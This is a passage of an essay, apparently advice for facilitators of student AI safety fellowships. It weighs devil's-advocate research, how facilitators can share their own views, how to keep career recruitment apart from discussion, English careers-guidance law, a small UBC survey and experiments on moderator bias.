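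Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their original position, so the exercise had apparently helped them convince themselves they had been right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether any of three kinds of devil's advocate would work as well as a sincere dissenter. Groups discussed a management issue over eight rounds, and then participants suggested as many solutions as they could. In some groups, nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In others, everyone knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing. In the rest of the devil's advocate groups, everyone knew that she believed it, so she differed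 from a real dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Participants who heard the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who heard a devil's advocate, and the three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly.

Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role, because you can't persuade an actor to change position. But the "sincere" dissenter in the 2001 experiment was also working for the experimenters and typing from a script. Her dissent helped because participants *believed* she meant it. A facilitator could in principle get the same benefit by planting a fake sceptic in the group, but that would be lying to people who came for an honest discussion, and they would be right to object when they found out.

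Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their views. But *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) found that a devil's advocate made three-person groups allocating money less likely to persist with a losing choice if their members had disagreed at the start. The technique may therefore help people who already disagree to take their differences seriously, but in a fellowship whose members all agree, it would have to create the disagreement, which is harder.

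Playing devil's advocate can also be unpleasant. According to Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?*, researchers found in 2014 that people assigned to give others negative feedback felt that their sense of belonging was threatened. A first-year student who has known the group for two weeks shouldn't have to spend the session arguing against its beliefs.

A better approach is to look for disagreement that already exists. Suppose the estimates on the six slips are 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Everyone may have nodded along that AI risk is "serious", but the highest estimate is 30 times the lowest. If the discussion has stalled in agreement, the facilitator can read out the range without saying who wrote what. This gives up some of the independence that the private vote protected, but it lets anyone with doubts know that at least one other person has them.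 Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to speak, even if the challenger is wrong.

The facilitator can also read out the doubts that participants wrote beside their numbers. The essay *Conviction by proxy* argues that an anonymous doubt should work better than an assigned objection because somebody in the room really holds it. That is plausible, but it assumes that people become defensive because an objection is insincere. Anonymity also means that nobody can ask the author what she meant. The facilitator should read the doubts word for word, since improving one makes it partly the facilitator's own.

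If the slips contain no real doubts either, the group can invite a sceptic for an evening, such as a graduate student in machine learning who thinks the danger is exaggerated. A visitor takes more organizing than slips and may dominate the discussion, but can respond to the group. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that the closest substitute for a dissenter is to spend several days writing pages on why the group is wrong, then face questions about them. Few fellows will do that in exam season, so it is more reasonable to ask the facilitator to do it once, before the course begins.

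### The facilitator's view, the second vote and the close

By this point, participants have heard both sides and one another, so the facilitator can state an opinion, as in committed impartiality. This should take about two minutes and include the main reason for the view and its weakest point. Stating the view openly means participants don't have to guess at a hidden bias, but some will defer to it, particularly those who know least about the subject. A facilitator who hasn't formed a view can say so instead.

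If the facilitator gives an opinion before the second vote, participants have time to question it. But the vote becomes harder to interpret, because part of any change will be due to the facilitator rather than the discussion. A facilitator who wants a cleaner measure can collect the slips first and give the opinion afterwards, as long as participants know this is the plan.

The second vote guards against false consensus, in which everybody goes along with the last confident speaker and assumes that the others are convinced. Participants again write a number, and this time they explain why it changed or stayed the same. Apart from the five minutes it takes, the vote's main drawback is that a facilitator who sees the average rise from 15% to 25% may feel that the evening went well, though a change in either direction doesn't show that by itself.

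At the end of the session, each person, including the facilitator, names one question they still can't answer. The facilitator doesn't try to produce a joint conclusion. This guards against pressure to agree and avoids a rousing final speech that would make the discussion feel like preparation for it. It can also leave people a bit deflated, especially after an evening about extinction. Some will want to know what they can do, and the facilitator can say where to find that information without ending the session with it. Chris also posts a link for anonymous feedback at each session, which a campus group can easily copy.

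### What existing guidance leaves out

Facilitator training tends to teach people how to run a discussion better than it teaches them how to handle their own opinions. One training prepared about 100 facilitators of effective altruism's online courses, including an introductory fellowship. They spent half of the main session taking turns moderating while others acted as difficult participants, and 80 of the 82 answers about the most valuable part named this exercise. The written tips included a good suggestion for groups in which everyone agrees, which was to ask whether anybody disagrees or can think of a reason why someone might. Participants can then offer a reason without having to play a role.

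In an optional session on common concerns and misconceptions, trainees voted for the misconceptions and critiques they had heard most often, then one person raised a critique and the others had to respond. Two of the 18 suggestions for improvement were for more guidance on playing devil's advocate, which the trainer planned to provide. Given Nemeth's results, playing the role better might not achieve much. The more serious weakness is that the session put misconceptions and critiques on the same list. A facilitator should correct a participant who has the facts wrong, but a critique may be right, and people who only practise replying to critiques may come to treat them all as misunderstandings. The trainer could easily add a round in which trainees have to strengthen a critique without rebutting it.

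Saeri and Noetel, who had earlier helped BlueDot train facilitators for its AI safety course, ran a similar course for community leaders in Australia and New Zealand. They teach facilitation as distinct from instruction and suggest constantly asking, "What is our purpose right now?" This question is useful for organizers who also recruit, because they may occasionally be leading a discussion to find next year's committee. Participants liked the course, and their confidence rose by about half a point on a five-point scale, with the smallest gain in asking questions. Only seven people completed the final survey, and it measured how the facilitators felt rather than how freely people in their groups could disagree.

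On its AI Safety Fundamentals site, BlueDot tells prospective facilitators that they will encourage participants to debate and consider more points of view. It also tells them that they will benefit from learning a lot about each participant's potential and may meet future colleagues. BlueDot offers training, a step-by-step guide for each week and £1,180 for leading one group, far more support than most student facilitators get. Neither BlueDot's appeal nor Chris's post includes a rule on when facilitators should share their own views.

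### When a prepared answer helps

Chris also advises facilitators to write their own answers to the exercises in advance, which gives them a benchmark and makes it easier to constructively challenge what participants say. The quotation marks in the heading for this advice, 'Prepare the "correct" answer', suggest that the answer is provisional, as does Chris's advice to refine it after the session.

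In an AI safety fellowship, a prepared answer helps with questions about what an argument means. Suppose a participant explains instrumental convergence by saying that AI systems will want to survive, as animals do. The facilitator should be ready to point out that the argument doesn't need a survival instinct, because a system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off. An unprepared facilitator may miss the mistake, and the group could spend twenty minutes rejecting a claim the argument doesn't make. Prepared answers also help with questions about technical terms, arithmetic and which premises a conclusion depends on.

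A facilitator who grades opinions against a prepared answer treats an open question as settled. If the exercise asks how likely a catastrophe is and the prepared answer is "about 20%", a participant who says 1% has to explain herself, while one who says 20% gets a nod, even if he copied the number from a podcast. For an open question like this, the facilitator should prepare the best case for a low number, the best case for a high one, and the hardest question to put to each. It also helps to write down what would change the facilitator's own number. If those notes haven't changed after three cohorts, the facilitator has probably been using them as an answer key.

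### Two hard questions

Halfway through the discussion, a participant turns to the facilitator and asks, "What do you personally think?"

"I'm just here to facilitate" is a poor reply because it sounds evasive to a participant who has read on the sign-up page that most of the organizers think the danger is serious. "Well, most people who really look into it end up pretty worried" is also poor. It reveals the facilitator's opinion while presenting it as a fact about other people, and it implies that anyone who isn't worried hasn't really looked.

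It is better to say, "I'll tell you at twenty-five to, when you've all had a proper go at it. I do have a view, and I don't want it to be the thing we spend the next half hour on." If she thinks that's silly and asks again, the facilitator should give a one-sentence answer and return to the discussion, since a mysterious silence would attract more attention than the opinion. When the time comes, the facilitator might say:

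> "I'd put it at about 15%. I worry most that companies may rely on these systems before anyone can check how they'll behave. My weakest assumption is that nobody would step in, and I don't know much about how governments react to emergencies. I also got the number partly from people I admire, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. What have I missed?"

She might then say, "OK, so I should probably go up to 15 as well." It is better for the facilitator to reply, "Only if you heard a reason that persuaded you. Which one was it?" than to accept the compliment. If she can't name one, she can leave her number where it was.

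The other question, "Should I change my degree for this?", usually comes near the end, sometimes from the person the organizers most hope to keep.

A poor reply is, "Honestly, if you think there's even a 10% chance, how could you not? You're exactly the sort of person the field needs." In the first sentence, the organizer goes straight from a belief about AI to telling her what to do with her life, without asking whether a different degree would help. The second is flattery, which is hard to turn down in front of five other people. Refusing to discuss the question is also a poor reply, because it is a serious question and she may take it to someone who knows less.

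The facilitator could say:

> "I can't tell you that, and I'm not neutral, because I hope some people here will work on this. I wouldn't decide tonight. What would you be giving up, and when do you have to choose? You may be able to try the work before you change anything."

If she replies, "But if the reading is right, isn't it irresponsible to wait?", the facilitator should acknowledge that time matters. The facilitator can say, "It might be right, and then a wasted year would be a real loss. But you can find out the deadline tomorrow, and you might learn more from taking one machine learning module next term than from me." The facilitator can then offer her a separate conversation about careers, preferably with someone who doesn't lead her group, and leave it to her to ask for it.

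## Separating career recruitment from facilitation

A campus group can separate career recruitment from facilitation by giving the two jobs to different people. A student who asks her facilitator whether to change her degree is then sent to someone who doesn't lead her discussion group and who may give her a better answer. The group can also run recruitment and discussion at different times, at separate events or through separate organizations, or give career advice only to people who ask for it. The organizers will still hope that some students enter the field, but they will have fewer chances to let that hope affect a discussion. Each arrangement also has drawbacks for the group.

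### Different people

If another organizer handles careers, a student can tell her facilitator that the week's argument seems unconvincing without wondering whether she will lose a recommendation. The facilitator also has less reason to keep her enthusiastic, because somebody else will talk to her about applications.

The main drawback of a separate career adviser is staffing, since a small group may have nobody to spare. The adviser also knows little about the student at first. Over six weeks, her facilitator may have noticed that she is excellent at finding flaws in experiments and bored by policy, but an adviser could talk with her for half an hour without learning either.

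This arrangement fails if the two organizers talk freely about participants, which is likely if they sit on the same committee or share a flat. If the facilitator mentions that a student is sharp but sceptical, the adviser learns what the arrangement was meant to keep from them. The two can agree that the facilitator will share an opinion of a student only at the student's request, for example as a reference. The student may still hear both organizers speak well of the field and count this as two independent opinions, even though they joined the same society for much the same reason.

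### Different times and events

A group can wait until a course ends to discuss careers. Students then won't make career plans based on an argument before the course has covered the best objection to it, and nobody will have to present a list of internships right after a discussion of extinction.

But outside programmes don't set their deadlines around a group's timetable, so a student may finish the course a fortnight after applications have closed. Many participants also never finish. At Georgia Tech, where technical cohorts shrank by about half, a rule like this would have kept career information from everyone who left, including anyone who left because they already wanted to do research and found the discussions slow.

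Delaying recruitment until the ninth week achieves little if facilitators spend the first eight deciding whom to approach, because participants who expect this still have a reason to hide their doubts. Putting careers in the last session isn't much better, since the whole course then seems to lead up to it. It is safer to keep a page of openings and deadlines that everyone can read from the first week and that facilitators don't bring up.

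A group can lead discussions and recruit for careers in the same term by holding separate events for each. Students who come to an evening called "Jobs in AI safety" know what they will hear, so the speaker can urge them to apply. But the group has to find another room and pay for another dinner, and some students who would have benefited won't come.

One proposal would make career development the main attraction of AI safety groups. Its author had done the marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group, where a poster inviting students to talk about AI brought in applicants but not talented machine learning students. The proposal was to imitate ML @ Berkeley, a club that accepted only about 7% of applicants and whose 50 members spent about 15 unpaid hours a week on projects and courses. The author still wanted students to think AI safety was important, but didn't think discussion had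 to be the main selling point.

A group like this is unlikely to pass off recruitment as open discussion, because students come to build skills and perhaps publish a paper. But it gives up most of what an introductory fellowship is for. A student could spend a year on safety projects without hearing a good argument that the danger is exaggerated.

Someone familiar with similar projects in Oxford worried instead that a group offering research projects might end up training people who want to make AI more powerful. Machine learning students want these projects so much that the group can't easily tell who cares about safety. Oxford therefore put a reading course first. The proposal's author replied that organizers could run a technical training course first and see how much participants cared. The social atmosphere might solve most of the remaining problem if the group talked about AI risk a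 lot at social events and invited safety researchers to dinner.

That reply shows how separation by event can fail. The organizers would stop trying to persuade people in a session that includes a text from each side, and would try to persuade them over dinner instead, where nobody is responsible for presenting the other side.

Projects also don't attract everyone. At the University of Southern California, a project-heavy technical curriculum drew 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester. But at UBC, Lucy and Josh offered an optional project during a mid-term break, and nobody completed one. Only two people came to their one-day project event, which was held the week before finals and offered no mentoring. Their technical skills course drew 26 applications for 15 places, even though it ran from five to nine on Thursday evenings.

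### Outside organizations

The most radical proposal is for students to stop building communities around AI safety and to recruit separately. Someone argued this when many effective altruism organizers were considering turning their groups towards AI. Recent technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, had drawn about 100 applicants for each place. If fewer than 1% of a club's members could get jobs in the field, the club would be hard to sustain and would waste much of its organizers' time. A pipeline built to get people into safety jobs would be more efficient. Existing online courses and skills workshops shared between universities could do most of what a good club did.

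The 1% figure, based on a hundred applicants per place, is a poor estimate of an applicant's chance of finding work because one person can apply to many employers. A commenter also pointed out that the advertisements listed few firm requirements, which encouraged unqualified people to apply. The commenter added that general AI clubs can thrive even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Demand for staff may have risen since then, if Rodriguez is right that organizations can't find enough suitable people.

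The proposal to split the two activities doesn't depend on that figure. A recruiter who works across many universities doesn't need any particular first-year to be convinced by week six, and a club that leaves recruiting to others can more easily accept it if she isn't. But the author wanted organizers to consider leaving their groups to become recruiters, and if they all did, nobody would be left to run the discussions. Another commenter noted that students are more likely to get involved in something local that they can attend in person.

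A group can stay open and still hand some of its recruitment work to an outside organization. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), advice for organizers who expect very capable AI within a few years, suggests that professors and graduate students who want to know more about safety research could request a call with Arkose, an outside organization. This saves the organizer time, and an outside adviser may know more about the research than the organizer does.

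Outside advisers may also have a stake in a student's decision. Kairos both runs SPAR and supports the groups that send members to it, and 80,000 Hours published Rodriguez's appeal. A university careers office has no such stake, but its staff may not have heard of most of the employers. A student would do well to consult both, and to ask the careers office especially about the options she would be giving up.

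Organizers can also recruit by choosing whom to refer. If they send a programme's details only to the three people who seemed most convinced, they have already done the first round of selection, even though the outside organization makes the final decision. Sending the details to everyone avoids this.

### Waiting to be asked

Under an opt-in rule, organizers offer career advice or follow-up only to participants who ask for it. The 2023 critic comes closest to this in advising organizers to stop trying to persuade people and to help those who are already motivated apply for things. The rule requires almost no resources, and it keeps organizers from inviting an undecided student to coffee without telling her that they want to discuss her future.

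The advice needs a definition of "already motivated". If organizers decide who seems motivated, they are still choosing whom to recruit, and they will probably notice the students who agree with them. It is fairer to count a student as motivated when she asks about careers.

An organizer who waits for students to ask for career advice will miss many of the less confident ones. A confident student will write to a stranger at a research organization, while an equally able one may assume that such jobs are for other people. Someone who ran research projects in Oxford thought the projects helped less confident students realise they could contribute. The group should therefore tell everybody once, in the same words, that advice is available.

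Opt-in also fails if students think they will gain by saying yes. Applicants to a selective course may tick a box about careers whether or not they want advice, so the group should ask after it has confirmed the places, and should let people change their minds. A message to every participant could read:

> "If you'd like to talk to someone about careers in AI safety, or about whether one would suit you, reply to this and we'll put you in touch with an organizer who doesn't lead your group. We won't follow up if you don't reply, and your facilitator won't know either way."

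The rule doesn't improve the advice itself. In Salamon's account, Alec asked for career advice and she mostly told him how to fit in, an answer she came to regret.

### Making career choice a shared question

A group could instead make recruitment part of the discussion and let participants argue about careers as freely as about AI. *University groups as impact-driven truth-seeking teams* proposes that students in effective altruism groups work like a small research team to figure out how they can do the most good with their lives. Members would look up and present arguments themselves, hold regular debates about which problem is most pressing, keep shared documents with the case for and against each cause, and estimate the benefits in spreadsheets.

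The author complains that the usual way of planning a student group can divide it into people who carry out a plan and people who are its targets. In a truth-seeking team, organizers would have to defend their career plans like everyone else. The author accepts that some promising students would choose a cause outside the movement, but thinks the world would still gain if they had reasoned well.

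This would be harder to do honestly in an AI safety group. An effective altruism group can in principle compare malaria, farm animals and AI without having chosen among them, but an AI safety group has already chosen AI. Its organizers also know far more about AI safety jobs than about medicine or the civil service. If they fill in a spreadsheet comparing careers, the AI safety row will have the best evidence and the most detail, and may look like the best option for that reason alone. A nurse or civil servant visiting for one evening could correct some of this imbalance.

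The author calls the idea rough and untested and raises several doubts about it. A course on comparing causes takes effort and might put off students who don't like maths, economics or philosophy. Busy students may not want to become a research team, and the movement might do more good by producing many effective altruists than by producing fewer people who compare causes well. A commenter who knew the movement's standard introductory course warned that people can quickly tire of abstract discussion about causes, and may come to treat the ideas as an intellectual exercise without asking what they mean for their own careers.

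The commenter suggested a shorter version, an event where participants propose causes and do some preliminary research on them. A fellowship could similarly spend one session comparing several careers, including AI safety. The session would need to be optional, because an honest discussion of what to do with one's life soon turns to money, family and self-doubt, which some students won't want to talk about in front of six classmates.

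### The case for combining the roles

Students often want advice from the facilitator because they know and trust that person. A facilitator who has heard a student think aloud for weeks can tell her that she underrates herself, or that the job she has in mind would bore her, and she may believe it. A careers adviser she has just met would have less evidence for such judgments.

Trust matters even more when the subject frightens a student. *The Short Timelines Strategy* suggests that as AI advances, emotional support could become a group's most important function, because students may feel both great urgency and complete powerlessness. When a frightened student asks her facilitator what she can do, it would be cold to answer with a referral form. A facilitator who knows of something useful the student could try should be able to tell her.

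Telling students about opportunities also helps them. Those whose friends or relatives work in technology will hear about paid research programmes anyway, so a facilitator who keeps quiet to protect the discussion mainly disadvantages students without those connections.

Groups are also short of people. Lucy and Josh had nobody to lead a course on AI governance, so they ran a drop-in reading group that averaged about five people a session. At the end of the first term, only one participant in the technical course wanted to become a facilitator. *The Short Timelines Strategy* advises organizers who do valuable research not to give it up for more organizing, and argues that organizers themselves have often had the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups. One commenter regretted much of the time spent starting a club because it left less time for building skills. Even if a group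 finds the extra volunteer a rule requires, that person therefore has less time for research or building skills.

Separating the roles can also hide a facilitator's motive, since one who never mentions careers may look neutral while hoping just as strongly that participants will choose to work in AI safety. AI Safety UCI, a student group at the University of California, Irvine, openly combined the roles in 2026. On the readings page for its eight-week programme, the group wrote that the course was meant to be "your first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research". Students who read this could take the organizers' hopes into account when judging the readings. But a student who only wanted to find out whether the danger was real might have concluded that the course wasn't for her.

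Trust and the value of information are good reasons for a facilitator to answer a student who asks about careers, but they don't justify approaching one who hasn't asked, particularly before she has made up her mind about the risk. Concern about hidden motives is a good reason to state the recruiting motive on the sign-up page, which a group can do whether or not it separates recruitment from facilitation.

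A group that keeps career talk out of its discussions may lose few recruits by doing so. In the first and last sessions of their technical course, Lucy and Josh asked participants to rate, anonymously and on a five-point scale, whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 respondents to 3.69 among 16, and the median stayed at 3.5. Even the small rise in the average may come from people leaving. If the 16 were all among the original 22, and the other six had averaged about 2.7, the average would have risen this much without anyone changing their answer. Josh, who facilitated, didn't get the impression that people were changing their career plans. This evidence comes from one term at one university, but it suggests that the sessions themselves recruit few people.

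### An example with four organizers

The first term at UBC gives realistic numbers for estimating how much organizer time separating recruitment from facilitation would take. Its 32 participants met in four groups for two hours a week, with about an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. Suppose a course like this has seven sessions, four organizers and eight members in each group. An organizer who leads one group would then spend 14 hours in sessions, not counting preparation.

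| Arrangement | Places | Hours each facilitator spends in sessions | Who gives career advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each organizer leads one group and advises its members | 32 | 14 | The student's own facilitator |
| One organizer does only careers, and one facilitator leads two groups | 32 | 14, 14 and 28 | The careers organizer |
| One organizer does only careers, and the course has three groups of eight | 24 | 14 | The careers organizer |
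| Each organizer leads one group and advises members of another | 32 | 14 | Another group's facilitator |

Reserving one organizer for careers either doubles a colleague's hours or removes eight places. UBC had already turned away 26 applicants, so with 24 places it would have turned away 34. The group could instead run three groups of ten or eleven people, which might work if many drop out. But participants would have less time to speak in the early weeks, when they are deciding whether to stay.

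Career advice also takes too little time to justify any of this. If half the participants ask for a 30-minute conversation, the total is eight hours, and if all of them ask, it is 16. Four facilitators sharing the conversations would each spend two to four hours on them over the whole course.

It therefore makes more sense for facilitators to answer career questions from one another's groups. This needs no extra staff, takes no more time than advising their own members, and gives every student an adviser who has never chaired one of her discussions. It works best if the organizers advise in a circle rather than swap in pairs. If Ana and Ben advise each other's groups, each has an obvious reason to ask how their own members are doing. They have slightly less reason to share information if Ana advises Ben's group, Ben advises Carla's, Carla advises Dev's, and Dev advises Ana's.

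The exchange has the same weakness as any separation by person, because four friends who run a club will talk about its members. The adviser also still hopes that the student will choose AI safety. UBC sorted its groups partly by technical knowledge, so a facilitator from the least technical group might know little about the jobs that interest students in the most technical one. In that case the student should be able to choose another adviser, including her own facilitator.

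A group with one organizer can't make this exchange on its own campus, but two such groups could do it by video call. Guest facilitators can also help. *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, the plan for another eight-week programme, lists PhD students among them. A PhD student who leads a few sessions and takes no part in choosing or recommending members has almost no recruiting role. But graduate students are busy, and the one who ran UBC's technical skills course generally recommends that safety researchers focus on research and facilitate only if it won't make them less productive.

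### Rules for credit courses and for English schools

Universities and schools have dealt with similar conflicts for longer. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative runs a DeCal, one of many student-led courses at the University of California, Berkeley. To offer such a course for academic credit, students must follow the university's rules, which the *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses* (2024) sets out in detail.

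The instructor of record is a faculty member, not the facilitator, and awards the final grades, approves the syllabus, supervises the facilitator and resolves complaints. Students are graded pass or no pass and must receive the requirements for passing in writing. First-time facilitators have to attend training. One unit of credit requires at least 45 hours of work, so a course of seven two-hour sessions would need at least another 31 hours of reading and writing.

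For an ordinary campus group, the most useful of these rules is the one that lets participants complain to someone who isn't a student organizer. If a fellowship participant thinks her facilitator is pressing her about careers, she can usually complain only to the facilitator's friends. A lecturer or a graduate student outside the committee could do this job in an hour or two a term.

The separation is less complete in practice than on paper. The facilitator and the faculty member together set up the records that support awarding credit, and the faculty member may see little of the teaching. Chalfant's *UCEP Investigation of Policies and Practices for Student-led Courses* (2017), a review sent to the university's president, found that every campus that ran such courses involved a faculty member. Davis expected that person to attend half the classes, while Berkeley expected attendance at only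 a small number. Student staff may also help choose who gets in. InnoD's *DeFac and TA Guide SP22* (2022), a Berkeley club's guide for its student teachers, gives advice on reading applications and lists a deadline for grading.

UC Berkeley's checklists for students, faculty and department chairs don't mention recruitment. A course for credit can openly prepare students for the job market, as *Data 198* does in data science. The rules protect students from poor teaching and unfair grades, but an AI safety facilitator could follow all of them and still urge the whole class to change careers.

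Section 42A of the Education Act 1997, added in 2011, requires state schools in England to provide independent careers guidance. Guidance counts as independent only if it comes from someone the school doesn't employ. That person must present it impartially and believe that it promotes the pupil's best interests. The duty began in September 2012 with pupils in years 9 to 11, and by 2022 it covered pupils aged 11 to 18, according to the House of Commons Library (2023).

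Schools have a conflict of interest similar to an organizer's. A school that teaches pupils up to 18 has places to fill, so it has a reason to encourage 16-year-olds to stay even if an apprenticeship would suit them better.

The Department for Education's *Careers guidance and access for education and training providers* (May 2025) explains how schools should apply the law. Impartial guidance shows "no bias or favouritism towards a particular institution, education or work option". Trained school staff may advise pupils individually if they do so impartially, but the school must also provide outside sources. Schools must arrange at least six encounters with providers of technical education or apprenticeships, and the last two are optional for pupils because some older pupils will already have decided. The government issued a new edition in 2026, which the Career Development Institute's *DfE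 publishes updated statutory guidance for careers provision* (2026) describes as a more limited update than the one before.

An AI safety group can't be impartial in this sense, because it exists partly to promote one kind of work, but it can refer students to an outside source of advice. Whenever organizers advertise a careers evening or offer a conversation, they can include the address of the university careers office and say that its staff don't mind whether students choose AI safety. The English compromise also suits small groups, since it lets someone inside the organization give advice as long as that person isn't the only source.

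But the English rule hasn't worked very well. Soon after it took effect, a parliamentary committee found that careers guidance was getting worse and called the transfer of responsibility to schools regrettable. The committee's chair, quoted in a news report by Nick Linford, accused schools of putting their own interests before their pupils' and caring more about filling places than about impartial advice. But independent advice can also be bad. Connexions, the outside service that schools had relied on before the rule, had left many people dissatisfied, and inspectors had found its provision inconsistent, according to the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th May 2013* (2013).

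About a decade after the duty began, the committee reported that many schools were still biased towards academic routes and that "simply informing pupils of the options available is not enough", according to FE Week's *Fund careers advisers directly to ease burden on colleges, DfE told*. Schools had to pay for guidance from their own budgets, and a 2014 estimate put the cost of meeting the recommended standards at £38,000 to £76,000 per school. EdCentral's article of the same title reports that the committee was also concerned that ministers had no system for monitoring schools' compliance with a newer law on giving outside providers access to pupils. A campus group that bans career talk from its sessions will have the same problem if nobody asks participants whether their facilitators keep to the ban.

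## Checking whether the discussion was open

Organizers can promise that doubts are welcome and keep career talk out of the sessions, but they still have to find out what happened in the discussions. Most groups already count attendance and how many members go on to work in the field, and funders want these figures too. The figures measure recruitment, so two groups that each send five members to research programmes have the same total, even if one group's members heard the best objections to the case for AI risk and the other's heard none.

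Attendance is also a poor measure of whether the discussion was open, because people come back for many reasons. Lucy and Josh, the founders at UBC, kept more participants than they had heard was usual, and wonder whether the free dinners explain it. The PhD student who taught their skills course also thought food was probably the main reason people stayed. A full room can also be cheerful because everyone who disagreed left early on.

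Before launching, Lucy and Josh set a goal of weekly "high-quality conversations about AI safety". They later admitted they hadn't defined "high-quality", which made it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. The survey figures they published are about careers.

### The career survey in British Columbia

The UBC survey asked participants how much they agreed with one statement, "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI", on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The average rose only slightly. Participants first answered after session 1, so the starting figure already includes any effect of that session. The results cover only one term because Josh forgot to repeat the survey in the next.

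| | After session 1 | After session 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 22 | 16 |
| Mean | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Answered 4 or 5 | 11 | 8 |

The last row follows from the medians. If an even number of people give whole-number answers and the median is 3.5, exactly half of them must have answered 4 or 5.

The mean rose by 0.28. Lucy and Josh didn't publish the spread of the answers, but a standard deviation of 1.2 is plausible for a scale like this. The standard error of the difference is then 1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/16), or about 0.39, so the rise is about 0.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, nearly half the time. A 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about 1.1. This calculation treats the two sets of respondents as different people. Many were probably the same people, which would make the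 true uncertainty somewhat smaller, but the forms were anonymous, so nobody can match them to correct for the overlap.

Dropout could also explain the whole rise if the six people missing at the end had scored a total of 16 points, or about 2.7 each. The medians make this a bit less likely, because three of the six would need to have agreed with the sentence, and the other three would need to have scored either 1, 1 and 2 or all 1s. A few people may have changed their answers. The course had accepted 32 people, so some of the 16 people may also have skipped the first form.

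Josh was surprised that the shift was so small. He believed AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction within a decade, and had hoped strong arguments would redirect many students, since students often put little thought into choosing a career. Most of his explanations concern obstacles. Openings are scarce, and some students face money worries or family expectations. UBC has few interested professors, no major AI safety organization nearby and no famous alumni in the field. Groups elsewhere run a series of programmes that take people from curiosity to a good position. Josh also suspects that members don't believe in the cause strongly enough to train without pay while applying for jobs, that people need months or years to fully absorb the arguments, and that hardly anyone rebuilds their life around an idea.

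Everything on this list is plausible, but it leaves out the possibility that some participants understood the arguments well by week seven and found them weak. An organizer who assumes that every unconvinced student had too little exposure will just make the next course longer.

The survey is mildly reassuring for people who fear that fellowships indoctrinate students. It showed no visible surge in plans to enter the field after seven evenings with a very worried facilitator. But the data are also compatible with an average rise of a full point, and career plans are a poor proxy for beliefs, since a student could leave convinced that extinction is likely and still want to be a nurse.

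The survey is discouraging for organizers who hope to recruit through discussion. Half of the respondents agreed with the sentence after one session, and half agreed at the end. Josh guesses that the group did influence some of the roughly seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and it may well have done so through contacts, skills and encouragement to apply.

### Moderators who take sides

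Nobody can tell from the UBC figures whether a facilitator swayed the discussion, because no group had a different kind of facilitator for comparison. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) includes such a comparison. Its participants were 107 students on a Yale politics course in autumn 2007, who discussed how their professor should assess them. One question was whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one. The other was whether to have a cumulative final exam or a midterm and a non-cumulative final. They met in 24 groups of four to six, discussed each question for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot. The votes were binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

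A graduate student moderated each group. For each discussion, the researchers randomly gave the moderator either a neutral script or one that favoured an option. Moderators with the partisan script read out one short statement at the start, one halfway through and one just before the vote. Otherwise they could only nod or shake their heads, and they complained that the script left them paralysed.

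The less popular options were the long paper and the cumulative exam. The table compares the students' confidential preferences beforehand with their votes.

| Question and moderator's script | Students | Wanted the less popular option beforehand | Voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| Papers, for the less popular option | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Papers, for the popular option | 34 | 4 | 1 |
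| Exams, neutral | 49 | 5 | 3 |
| Exams, for the less popular option | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| Exams, for the popular option | 31 | 4 | 0 |

Support for the long paper tripled in groups whose moderators argued for it and barely changed in groups with neutral moderators. In the vote, 37.5% of students in the first set of groups chose the long paper, compared with 17% in the neutral groups. The 95% confidence interval for that 20-point difference is almost zero to 41 points. On exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced the popular one's share from 94% to 74%, with a confidence interval of 4 to 36 points. Moderators who backed the popular option had less effect, but most students already agreed with them.

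These intervals are probably too narrow. Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent because they had randomly assigned them to groups. But they gave each script to a whole group, and one persuasive student could have influenced everyone else in it. With only 24 groups, correcting for this would probably move the lower end of the long paper's interval below zero.

Students who follow a moderator may still have thought the question through. The moderators who favoured the long paper pointed out that three short papers need three separate ideas, which is a decent reason. Spada and Vreeland combined the endorsement with this argument, so they couldn't tell how many students had weighed the argument and how many had just gone along with a graduate student.

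Other research suggests that whether moderators take a side matters more than how active they are. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, summarises experiments in which telling moderators to be active or passive did not affect individual opinions. The group's opinion affected individuals on only 4 of 34 questions. Spada and Vreeland, apparently discussing the same experiments, note that the moderators didn't express views. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the moderators were local leaders and officials. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' conclusions, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own. However, the researchers recorded the moderators' preferences a week later, so the groups may also have influenced the moderators a little.

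Researchers have since looked at citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public, usually chosen by lot, study a policy question and make recommendations. In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, Newig reviewed 92 studies of assemblies and similar bodies and found substantial evidence that experts influence what members recommend, partly through the facilitators who pass on what experts say. The influence was strongest when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or the organizers chose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Members judged more independently when they had plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators.

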